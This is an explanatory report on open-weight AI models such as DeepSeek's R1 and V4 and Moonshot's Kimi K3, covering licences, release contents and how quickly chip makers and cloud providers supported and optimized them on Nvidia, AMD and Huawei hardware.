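# Open-weight AI models and their uptake by chip makers and platforms: the evidence on openness, diffusion and safety

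## What an open-weight release is and how it reaches users

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and change it, without going through the developer's app. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it over the internet. Other people therefore do much of the work of spreading an open-weight model, chiefly the chip makers who adapt it to their hardware and the cloud companies that sell access to it.

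Meta's Llama models were the early reference point for open-weight large language models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama and its architecture as they rushed to respond to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They did not depend on Llama for long. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, published DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 under terms that, according to the brief, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and resell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence probably mattered as much as the model's ability, because it let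 cloud companies sell R1 without negotiating with anyone.

### What the files contain

DeepSeek's later model V4-Pro, which appeared as a preview and then as an official release in August 2026, is an example of an open-weight release. Its page on Hugging Face, a model hub (a site that stores and distributes model files), lists a few text files, the largest about 13 kB, and dozens of weight files of 13.9 GB each. The small files have names like those in DeepSeek's earlier releases, including LICENSE, README.md and config.json. The config.json file records the model's shape, such as the number and size of its layers, so that other software can load the weights correctly. The README, or model card, describes the model and how to run it.

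Developers usually publish a technical report with the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers the architecture in detail, down to learning rates and batch sizes, but gives much less detail about the training data. It puts the corpus at more than 32 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and lists categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, which is too little information for anyone to rebuild the corpus. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, written for the chip maker AMD, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) observe that most open-weight releases leave out the training corpora and the complete recipe, or document them only in part. Such disclosure has been getting rarer, and without it outsiders cannot reproduce the results or check whether test questions leaked into the training data.

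### Where open-weight ends and open-source begins

People in the industry often call any downloadable model "open source". DeepSeek announced R1 as "fully open-source", although the announcement offers code, weights and a report but no training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in its Open Source AI Definition, whose approval InfoQ (2024) reported that November. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

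The Allen Institute for AI aimed to meet this standard with *Olmo 3* (2025). The table compares Olmo 3 with V4-Pro and a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| | GPT-5.6 (closed) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | Olmo 3 (open-source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Public | Public, with checkpoints from each training stage |
| Training code | Private | Absent from the release; the report gives many settings | Public |
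| Training data | Private | A description by category | Public |
| Who can run it | OpenAI and its partners | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone with enough hardware |

Olmo 3's place in the last column is based on what its developers published, because the Open Source Initiative does not certify individual models. Its volunteers did test the definition on some older models. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, an earlier OLMo passed, as did Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components or their legal terms. A few others, including BLOOM and Falcon, would probably have passed with a different licence.

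Some critics think even this standard is too low, because a developer can meet it while withholding training data that it cannot legally share. The Initiative replies that the law often allows developers to train on data, such as medical records, but forbids them to share it, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because engineers who want to modify a finished model mostly work from its weights and training code. That argument seems right about modification but is less persuasive about auditing, because a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data itself. The Initiative accepts that its definition makes full reproduction possible but does not require it.

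Licences vary among open-weight models too. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, added a clause to the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 model. The clause requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model.

### From published file to answered question

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Turning the published file into an answer on someone's screen requires several pieces of software and hardware, which have different owners.

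The hub comes first, and its operator decides what to host, but any account holder can upload a copy of someone else's model, altered or not. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V3* page, for example, shows a copy of V3 under the account name Vincey54. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that strangers may have modified or repackaged a model before it reaches an organisation. The companies advise checking a cryptographic signature against the original before testing anything else.

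A program called an inference engine then loads the weights into the memory of one or more chips and serves many users at once. Two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, are open-source projects, so their maintainers decide which architectures and chips to support, and outside companies can contribute code. When an engine already supports the model's architecture, starting the engine takes little more than one command. DeepSeek's model card for the August release, reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, gives such a command for a single machine with four Nvidia GB300 processors.

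V4-Pro fits on one machine partly because of its design. It has 1.6 trillion weights, but it is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its weights sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In each layer, the model sends a token to 6 of 384 experts, plus one that processes every token. Each token uses about 49 billion weights, roughly 3% of the total. This reduces computation, but memory still has to hold every expert because the next token may need different ones.

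Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 1.6 trillion weights would fill 3.2 terabytes; at 4 bits, they would fill 0.8. DeepSeek already ships V4's experts in a 4-bit format. AMD converted them to another 4-bit format, and its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4* reports that the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 95.38 to 94.77. That loss is small, but the test is easy, and the result doesn't show how the conversion affects work on long documents or hard programming tasks. Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1* goes much further and offers a version at 1.58 bits. If that figure held across all of R1's 671 billion weights, they would take about 133 GB, against 671 GB at 8 bits, and could fit on a very well-equipped workstation.

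The engine relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of the model on one type of chip. DeepSeek's engineers write that V4 would have broken down into hundreds of small operations, but they merged most of these into larger kernels to save time. They designed one combined kernel scheme for the traffic between experts and tested it on Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. On both, it ran general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as versions without the merging. The code they published is written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so anyone who wants the same scheme on another chip has to write that version themselves. Making a model run correctly and fast on a chip it was not written for is called a port.

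The last limit is the chip itself. A model's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between them. In DeepSeek's published calculation for hardware makers, sending one token to one expert and back transfers 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token. The expert performs 6*hd* operations on the token, where *d* is the expert's width, 3,072 in V4-Pro. That is 2*d*, or 6,144, operations per byte. A chip can complete all its communication while it computes if the ratio of its computing speed to its link speed is no higher than this. DeepSeek's engineers argue that once links are fast enough to meet this condition, making them faster brings little benefit, and chip designers should use the silicon for something else. Chip makers decide whether to follow this advice, since they control the hardware and usually the low-level software that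 kernels depend on.

Most people use the model through a cloud service, at the end of this chain. DigitalOcean, for example, sells access to the August version of V4-Pro, and its customers never handle the weights. The host chooses the quantization, filters and price, and adds its own terms. NVIDIA (2026) lists that version on its trial service from 24 August, eleven days after it appeared on Hugging Face, under NVIDIA's terms of service as well as the MIT licence. Anyone who runs the model on a private machine makes these choices themselves, including whether to keep any safeguards. People disagree sharply about whether that freedom does more good than harm.

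Anyone who has the weights can also make new models from them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change what it does or how it behaves. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the output of another. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published six small models, built on Llama and Qwen (Alibaba's open-weight family) and trained on R1's output to imitate its reasoning. A model made from another by further training, merging or adaptation is called a derivative. AMD uses this term for its 4-bit V4-Pro.

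### Why each party takes part

DeepSeek sold access to R1 from the first day, at $2.19 per million output tokens, but it also released the weights, which allowed other companies to offer the model for less. The return on an open release therefore has to come from elsewhere. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at Chinese laboratories see open release as a way to gain credibility, and that companies hope to attract many users who will go on to buy other products. Alibaba can sell those users cloud services. DeepSeek has no cloud business of comparable scale, but it has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public-sector clients. Competition also pushes companies to release weights. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models until the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. How much money any of this makes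 is unclear, and the Stanford brief does not resolve this.

A chip maker's interest is simpler, because few buyers want a processor that cannot run the models they have chosen. AMD used DeepSeek-V3 to advertise its Instinct processors and provided instructions for serving the model through SGLang. AMD's researchers also trained their own model, Instella-MoE, entirely on AMD processors and published the data mixtures and training code with the weights. Liu and colleagues present this as a contribution to reproducible research, and it also shows that AMD's chips can train such a model.

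A host can offer an open-weight model without paying to train it. It pays for chips and electricity, and under the MIT licence it owes the developer no fees. The drawback is that every rival can offer the same model, so hosts have to compete on price, speed or location. According to the Stanford paper, Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa.

None of these companies needs the developer's permission, but they may still work with the developer. DeepSeek says in its notes to V3 that it partnered with hardware vendors and open-source communities to provide several ways of running the model. Some of the uptake that looks spontaneous on release day was therefore probably prepared with the developer's help.

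### Four meanings of "adoption"

Claims that the industry has "adopted" a model can mean different things. The weakest form of adoption is announced support, where a company states that the model runs on its chips or service. Such a statement may be true but omit how fast or accurately the model runs, or which features do not work yet.

Working support means that other people can follow public instructions and get correct answers at a usable speed. This support may come after a model's release. DeepSeek noted in R1's model card that Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, did not yet support the full model directly, though the distilled versions could be run like any Qwen or Llama model. Published launch instructions, such as SGLang's for running V3 on a Huawei Atlas server with 4-bit weights, are better evidence of support than a press release, but only measured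 results show how well the model runs.

Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. Hugging Face counted 84 downloads in a month for AMD's 4-bit version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has a working recipe and a published test score. AMD's customers may use V4-Pro without adding to that count, since they can download the original files or convert them themselves. A cloud company can also download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated test may inflate the count by downloading the same files repeatedly.

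Most readers take "adoption" to mean actual use, that is, questions answered or tokens processed. Use is the hardest of the four to observe. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source has complete data on it, because anyone with sufficient hardware can run an open model. A cloud service can count its own traffic and may publish the figures, but a company that runs the model on its own servers has no reason to report its use.

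## Which chip makers and clouds announced support for DeepSeek's models, and how fast

Announced support is weak evidence of adoption, but its speed can be measured by counting the days between the publication of a model's weights and a company's first statement that the model runs on its chips or service. The first of the large cloud companies took nine days to offer R1 in January 2025. By September of that year, two Chinese chip makers had a new DeepSeek model running on the day it came out, which vendors call day-0 support. It is less clear why support came faster, because some vendors had the later models before the public did.

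### The first three weeks after R1

DeepSeek was working with AMD before it published R1. On 7 January 2025, twelve days after V3 came out, AMD announced that V3 ran on its Instinct processors. It wrote that developers could use the model on them "right from Day-0" and credited close collaboration with DeepSeek's team. The post includes SGLang instructions and a score of 95.2% on GSM8K, so customers could check AMD's claim themselves. AMD also wrote that V3 could process images, but the model handles only text.

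R1 followed on 20 January. The table lists the main announcements of the next weeks.

| Company | Date in 2025 | Days after R1 | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 29 January | 9 | R1 as a cloud service, with distilled models for laptops to follow |
| AWS | 30 January | 10 | R1 on servers that the customer rents; distilled models on AWS's own chips |
| Nvidia | 31 January | 11 | Full R1 on a trial website |
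| Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow | 1 February | 12 | V3 and R1 as a cloud service on Ascend hardware |
| Tencent Cloud | 2 February | 13 | A tool for setting up R1 |
| Gitee AI and MetaX | 2 February | 13 | Four R1-based models on MetaX chips |
| Alibaba Cloud | 3 February | 14 | A tool for setting up V3 and R1 |
| Moore Threads; Hygon | 3 February | 14 | Support for V3 and R1 on their own chips |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 4 February | 15 | Access to R1 through partners |
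| Intel | 6 February | 17 | Three distilled models in its software |

The date for Microsoft comes from the record of its post, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). Microsoft offered R1 as a serverless endpoint, which means that it runs the machines and customers only send questions. It added a content filter that customers could switch off. For laptops, Microsoft planned much smaller models. According to Neowin's *Microsoft brings DeepSeek R1 to Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, developers with Copilot+ PCs would first get a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, and later versions with 7 and 14 billion.

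BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS* (2025), a reprint of the announcement by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes four ways to use the models. Two gave customers the full R1, but customers had to choose and rent the servers. The other two offered only smaller, distilled models, and one of these used Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips. Size probably explains the difference. The full R1 needs at least 800 GB of fast memory at 8 bits per weight, according to the technology site The Stack, and AWS demonstrated it on a machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors. Amazon could therefore advertise R1 on its cloud and DeepSeek models on its own chips, even though it demonstrated the full model on Nvidia hardware.

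Nvidia offered the full R1 model as a NIM microservice, its name for a package that bundles a model with the software to serve it (Pounds, *DeepSeek-R1 Now Live With NVIDIA NIM*). TechPowerUp's *DeepSeek-R1 Goes Live on NVIDIA NIM* (2025) reproduced the announcement on 31 January. At first developers could only try the model on Nvidia's website, and the downloadable package came later. Intel's support was narrower. *Intel's OpenVINO 2025.0 Brings Support For Deepseek Models, Better AI Performance* (Larabel, 2025) lists three distilled versions of R1 that Intel's software for running models could now handle. The largest has 8 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for the full R1.

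Most of the Chinese announcements came during or just after the Lunar New Year holiday. Jiang reports in *Tech war* that Huawei's cloud unit worked through the holiday with SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up that hosts models, to offer V3 and R1 on Huawei's Ascend cloud service. SiliconFlow published prices for both models. Huawei claimed that they performed as well as DeepSeek's models running on "global premium" GPUs, but neither company named the chips in the service. Goh and Lin (2025) report in *Chinese chip makers, cloud providers rush to embrace homegrown DeepSeek* that analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, nevertheless called the news a "watershed moment" the next day.

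Other Chinese clouds focused on making deployment easy. Li reports in *Top Chinese cloud platforms rally behind DeepSeek* that Tencent Cloud promised developers could set up R1 in three minutes, and that Alibaba Cloud offered one-click deployment of V3 and R1. Baidu let users test both models for free until 18 February.

The smaller chip makers tended to be vaguer. Moore Threads wrote that it would open its computing cluster to V3 and R1, but published no result. The Star's *Tech war* dates that post to Tuesday, 4 February, a day later than Goh and Lin do. Hygon said that its accelerators would be able to support both models, and Iluvatar CoreX said that it was working with partners to provide access to R1. Gitee AI, a site for developers, was more specific, saying that it was serving four "DeepSeek-R1-based" models from MetaX processors. The phrase suggests distilled versions.

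On 10 February, *20 Global Tech Giants Announce Integration with DeepSeek* (2025), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, counted 20 companies that had announced support. Eight are chip makers, and the other twelve mostly sell cloud services or software. The list counts Intel's support for three small models the same as Nvidia's support for the full R1. It omits IBM, although Constellation Research's *AWS, Microsoft Azure, IBM watsonx.ai add DeepSeek models via custom import* reports that IBM planned to let customers load R1 models into its watsonx service. The count is a fair indication of how many companies wanted to be associated with DeepSeek, but not of how many could run R1 well, or at all.

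### Later releases

The gap between release and first support mostly disappeared with DeepSeek's later models. The table compares three of them with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

| Model | Weights published | Who claimed support, and when | Days to first claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | Huawei Ascend and Cambricon, same day | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 preview | 24 April 2026 | Huawei Ascend, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, same day; four more chip makers for the Flash version only | 0 |
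| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Ascend, same day | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | No chip maker named at release; DeepSeek's own code for Ascend and Nvidia chips around 1 December | Up to 82 |

The evidence of chip makers' support for V3.2-Exp is better than most of what companies offered in February 2025. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Huawei and Cambricon supported the model with reproducible inference pipelines, released alongside the weights. Developers could run the code and see how well it worked.

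V4 drew in more vendors. Alongside V4-Pro, DeepSeek published a smaller version, Flash, with 284 billion weights. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists what each chip maker claimed. Huawei covered both versions on three generations of Ascend hardware. Cambricon also covered both and put its code on GitHub, while Moore Threads uploaded ready-to-run packages to ModelScope, a Chinese model hub. MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head claimed day-0 support for Flash alone. At 4 bits per weight, Flash would take up about 142 GB, less than a fifth of what Pro needs, so it was much easier to fit in memory. Intel and Amazon's chip business had similarly started with distilled models when they added support for R1.

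TrendForce calls this the first time Chinese chips had collectively been ready at launch, and says that only Nvidia had managed it before. The second claim seems to conflict with the record for V3.2-Exp and with AMD's announcement for V3. The number of vendors, which rose from two to eight, does seem new in April 2026.

Kimi K3 suggests that support at release had spread beyond DeepSeek's models. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026), and sold access through its own service for eleven days before it published the weights. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Ascend both supported K3 at release. Supporting K3 was a bigger task than supporting R1 because K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot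 just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* estimates fill about 1.4 TB even in a 4-bit format.

In tests described in Moonshot's technical report, K3 wrote faster kernels for Nvidia's H200 and another supplier's processors. This is evidence of K3's programming skill, but it leaves open whether the other supplier's chips could serve K3 to users. Some coverage read too much into the tests. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, infers from them that K3 can run outside Nvidia's ecosystem.

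V4.1-Flash is the exception in the table. It has 552 billion weights and a new architecture, which uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek (2026) named no chip maker in its release post, but promised to work with the open-source community on inference support and invited anyone with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch. The DeepSeek page on Hugging Face showed commands for vLLM and SGLang on release day, but these look like the site's standard templates and do not prove that either engine could run the model.

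In December, DeepSeek made much of its porting work public. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the company published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, under a licence that allows commercial use. The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek said that the Ascend system was already handling substantial traffic, so the port must have worked for some time before the announcement. The 82 days are therefore an upper limit. Other vendors may also have run the model earlier without DeepSeek mentioning them.

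### How much of the speed came from openness

Publishing the weights allowed more companies to support DeepSeek's models. Even Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent added them, though all three develop competing models. Intel could choose the distilled versions that suited its hardware. The developer of a closed model decides which partners may hold the weights, and is unlikely to sign agreements with 20 companies in three weeks.

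The case that openness also made support fast is weaker. V3 provides a rough test because it shares R1's architecture, and most of the engineering carries over. Huawei Cloud announced its V3 service 37 days after V3's release and Alibaba Cloud 39 days after, both together with R1. In the meantime, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store and set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, as Goh and Lin recount. From these dates, I think publicity and customer demand hurried the clouds more than the availability of the weights did, since anyone could have downloaded V3 throughout January. The comparison is imperfect, though, because V3's licence was stricter than R1's.

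Whoever wrote the day-0 support code for V3.2-Exp almost certainly had access to the model before its release. The model introduced a new attention method (attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), so chip makers needed new kernels for it. They could hardly have written and tested those within hours of first seeing the model.

Huawei confirmed this for V4. *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Huawei engineers who said on a livestream that the two companies had collaborated closely before the release, and that this had significantly improved inference on Huawei's systems. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported that DeepSeek had given Chinese chip makers, including Huawei, a head start of several weeks on V4 but had not shown the model to Nvidia and AMD (*DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia,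 sources say*, Virginia Business, 2026). Developers usually show those two companies a coming model so that they can prepare their software. The story relies on two unnamed sources, according to the copy in The Standard. V4 came out 57 days after the report of 26 February, so the head start may have grown to two months or more, unless DeepSeek gave the American companies access in the meantime.

If the Reuters account is right, AMD had no early access to V4-Pro, so its experience gives some idea of what a vendor can do without such access. *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked AMD's newest chip. On 25 April, a day after the release, the chip could run V4-Pro, but each user received fewer than three tokens per second. Twenty-six days later, each chip was producing more than thirty times as many tokens. AMD could have claimed support almost immediately,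 but it needed most of a month to make that support very useful. AMD did not need DeepSeek's permission for this work because the weights were public, which is probably the strongest point in favour of openness in this episode.

*Bringing Up DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD MI300X* (2026) reports that, in early May, the smaller V4 model did not work with vLLM on AMD's older MI300X chip. One obstacle it discusses is the chip's version of the 8-bit number format. Vendors have little reason to announce such failures, and this one became known because people who wanted to use the chip logged their attempts. Nvidia probably needed early access least, since DeepSeek's public kernel code for V4 was already in CUDA.

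Kimi K3 further weakens the link between openness and speed. Under its licence, a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*). Alibaba Cloud would almost certainly fall under that rule, so its support on release day probably involved a private arrangement, much like one a closed developer might make with a chosen cloud. K3 also reached the market amid an American debate about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

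Openness best explains how many companies took up these models and why latecomers could catch up. Early access better explains support on the first day, and a developer can grant such access whether or not it publishes the weights.

### What companies mean by "support"

Almost all of these claims come from companies describing their own products, and "day-0" does not mean the same thing in all of them. TrendForce counts day-0 adaptation only if a vendor has finished its compatibility work, performance tuning and stability checks by launch. AMD has used the term more loosely. When AMD (2026) announced day-0 support for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 that August, its list of key points included "benchmark placeholders", apparently spaces for results still to come.

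Cloud providers also use "available" to mean different things. AWS offered R1 from 30 January 2025, but customers who wanted the full model had to manage rented servers until March. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* then described the company as the first cloud provider with a fully managed, generally available R1. Microsoft had listed a serverless R1 six weeks earlier. Both statements can be true if Microsoft's service did not yet count as generally available, but the distinction would have made little difference to a customer who just wanted to query the model.

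The work continues after a company announces support, as AMD itself has said: "Day 0 is one day. Production is every day after that." Microsoft later described months of joint engineering with AMD to make R1 and V3 run competitively on AMD's MI300 processors.

Chip makers can also announce support before enough chips are available. Huawei said in April 2026 that its entire SuperNode line, which links many Ascend processors into one system, was ready for V4. Jungco reports DeepSeek's warning that V4's throughput might still be limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei expected to ship its newest SuperNodes in large numbers.

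## How well the models ran on different chips when tested

In 2026, engineers outside the chip companies tested how well DeepSeek's V4 models ran on several kinds of hardware. V4-Pro worked on Nvidia's newer chips on the day of its release. On AMD's latest chip it was almost unusable at first but improved greatly within a month. People who put the smaller V4-Flash on older AMD and Huawei hardware had to repair much of the software themselves.

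### The steps of a port

A model's weights have to fit in memory before it can run. V4-Pro's weights take up 3.2 TB at 16 bits each, or 0.8 TB at 4 bits. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 64 GB of memory, so the weights alone would need 50 of these chips at 16 bits or 13 at 4 bits. Both figures are too low because the chips also need working memory, and the 4-bit figure is also low because DeepSeek stores most of the weights outside the experts at 8 bits.

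Much of the working memory holds the key-value cache, a record of the earlier tokens in a conversation. The cache saves the model from processing the whole text again for every new token, but it grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. DeepSeek puts the main part of this cache at 890 bytes per token for V4.1-Flash, roughly a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash. A conversation of a million tokens therefore takes about 0.9 GB on the newer model and 3.6 GB on the older one. A hundred such conversations on V4-Flash would need about 360 GB, more than twice the 142 GB its weights would take at 4 bits.

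The chip must also handle the number format. If it can't multiply 4-bit numbers, software has to convert the weights to a larger format, which takes more memory if done once in advance and more time if done continually. If the chip does support the format, the benefit for now comes from storing and reading less data. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, current hardware multiplies 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers.

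V4 needs separate kernels for its two kinds of attention and for the steps that send tokens to experts and combine the results. One kind of attention compresses every 4 tokens of earlier text into a single entry and selects the most relevant entries, while the other compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. If a kernel is missing, the engine may fall back on a long string of general-purpose operations, which can give the right answer but very slowly. Kernels can also go out of date quickly. V4.1-Flash came out less than five months after V4 with a single, redesigned kind of attention and a new memory component, so chip makers probably had to redo much of their work.

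DeepSeek wrote most of V4's merged kernels in TileLang, a programming language made for writing kernels. Programmers working directly in CUDA must decide how thousands of threads divide the work and where each piece of data sits on the chip. In TileLang, they describe operations on blocks of data, called tiles, and the compiler works out much of the rest. It chooses memory layouts, checks for conflicting memory accesses and uses a theorem prover to verify that its optimizations are valid. The compiled kernels can also match the output of hand-written CUDA bit for bit, so engineers can test them against an exact standard.

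TileLang could ease porting because it leaves more of the hardware-specific work to the compiler. Once someone has adapted the compiler to a new chip, engineers can keep much of the kernel code and retune it. DeepSeek says it uses the language for quick development and good performance, though. Code that suits one chip's memory may still run slowly on another.

A model of V4-Pro's size also has to run across many chips. The engine can put different experts on different chips, split each large matrix across chips (tensor parallelism) or give each group of chips a different set of consecutive layers (pipeline parallelism). Each method requires the chips to exchange different data, and engineers often combine methods. A combination that few people have tried may have bugs that don't appear when each method is used alone.

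After porting a model to a new chip, engineers have to check that its output is correct. Chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so even a good port rarely matches the original exactly. Engineers compare each layer's results with those of a trusted version, then try the whole model on test questions. Speed tests can't replace these checks, because a model with a faulty layer can produce tokens just as fast.

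The last step is tuning, in which engineers merge more operations, change how they split the model and add features such as multi-token prediction, where a small extra part of the model guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them all at once. They also choose how many requests to process together. Larger groups raise a chip's total output but slow the response to each user, so a speed figure is hard to interpret without the number of users served at once.

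### V4-Pro on Nvidia and AMD chips

SemiAnalysis runs an open-source benchmark called InferenceX. Its engineers used public software and launch instructions for each chip, recorded the results whether good or bad, and repeated the tests as the software changed. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD supplied some of the instructions. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports the results for V4-Pro from its release to 6 June, plotting total output per chip against the speed each user gets for each setup. The benchmark measures a chip with the software available for it on a given day, which is what a customer would get, so it can't show how fast the chip could be with better software.

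| Chip and engine | At or soon after release | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, vLLM | Worked at once; about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt | Nearly 500,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300, TensorRT-LLM | Invalid output by default for over a week | Strong with large groups of requests |
| AMD MI355X, SGLang | 1–2 tokens per second per user, at 8 bits | Over 100 times the throughput, with 4-bit experts |
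| AMD MI355X, ATOM | One request at a time | Up to 512 requests at a time |

On Nvidia's chips, vLLM and SGLang could run DeepSeek's original files at release, and most of the published instructions worked without major problems. DeepSeek's CUDA kernels and the engines' long history on Nvidia hardware probably helped.

Software improvements alone raised the output of each B200 processor from about 650 tokens per second to almost 1,100, as the hardware and its power use stayed the same. These numbers are calculated from the B200 figures in the table, which are for a speed of 50 tokens per second for each user. The calculation uses Shan and colleagues' allowance of 2.17 kW for each processor, including its share of the data centre's overhead.

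The best results by June came from Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 processors through one fast network. Traffic between V4-Pro's experts can stay inside the rack, whereas B200 and B300 systems have to use a slower network beyond eight processors. With multi-token prediction, a million output tokens cost an estimated $0.156 on the GB300, again at 50 tokens per second for each user. The estimate assumes requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and depends on SemiAnalysis's own model of hardware and running costs.

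Nvidia's own inference engine, TensorRT-LLM, did much worse at first. V4-Pro represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, but one of the engine's kernels could only handle 4,096, the length that V4-Flash uses. The code originally stopped with an error if the length was unsupported, but Nvidia's engineers removed that check without extending the kernel. For more than a week, anyone who ran V4-Pro with the default settings got invalid text instead of an error. SemiAnalysis's engineers found the fault and wrote a fix, which Nvidia accepted. vLLM and SGLang ran the same model on the same chips, so the chips weren't the cause.

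At release, SemiAnalysis could find only one SGLang recipe for AMD's MI355X. It was slow, giving each user 1 to 2 tokens per second, and it needed a version of the model converted to 8 bits because the original files did not work. AMD's own engine, ATOM, was somewhat faster but could serve only one request at a time.

Over the next month, AMD's SGLang team increased throughput more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing general-purpose PyTorch operations with specialized kernels. TileLang provided a quick improvement on this chip. Within days of the release, the team moved parts of V4's attention from slow PyTorch code to TileLang kernels. On 19 May, it replaced one of these with a kernel written in Triton, another kernel language.

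The hundredfold figure needs care because its chart compares an 8-bit version from 25 April with one from 27 May that stores the experts at 4 bits. Halving the experts' size would at most roughly double how fast the chip can read them, although it also frees memory for more requests. New kernels must therefore account for most of the improvement. The later tests also went up to 1,024 simultaneous requests, which extended the curve into a range the first version never reached. The smaller, thirtyfold gain on SemiAnalysis's tracking page probably comes from comparing different points on the curves. Either way, the starting speed was so low that a large multiple was fairly easy to achieve.

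With the new kernels, AMD's MI355X began to beat Nvidia's older H200 under some loads, but it still trailed the GB300. Neither SGLang nor vLLM could split V4-Pro across several AMD machines the way large services do, and progress on AMD was much slower with vLLM than with SGLang. AMD's customers could use V4-Pro by June, but they had fewer good ways to run it than Nvidia's customers did.

### Huawei's Ascend 950DT

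The second half of the SemiAnalysis article covers V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT but gives no speed in tokens per second. It analyzes Huawei's documents and a trace, a timeline showing which operation ran on which part of the chip. The article credits the trace to SemiAnalysis and Huawei jointly. Its heading refers to V4-Pro, while the text describes V4-Flash running as 16 cooperating processes.

The trace shows considerable optimization. The chip ran several operations at once, and some added no time because they finished while others were still running. A small general-purpose processor on the chip planned the attention work for each step, so the chip did not have to wait for the main computer. Shan and colleagues conclude from this that Huawei had a working, optimized system on the day of release. In their view, only Nvidia's software was ready as early.

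That conclusion may well be right, but the published material doesn't show whether a 950DT is faster or cheaper than a B200. SemiAnalysis wrote that it had measured Huawei's chips and would publish a comparison with the H200 and B200 on the same benchmark. DeepSeek tested its expert kernel on Huawei and Nvidia chips, but compared it only with less merged versions of the kernel, so the results don't show which chip is faster.

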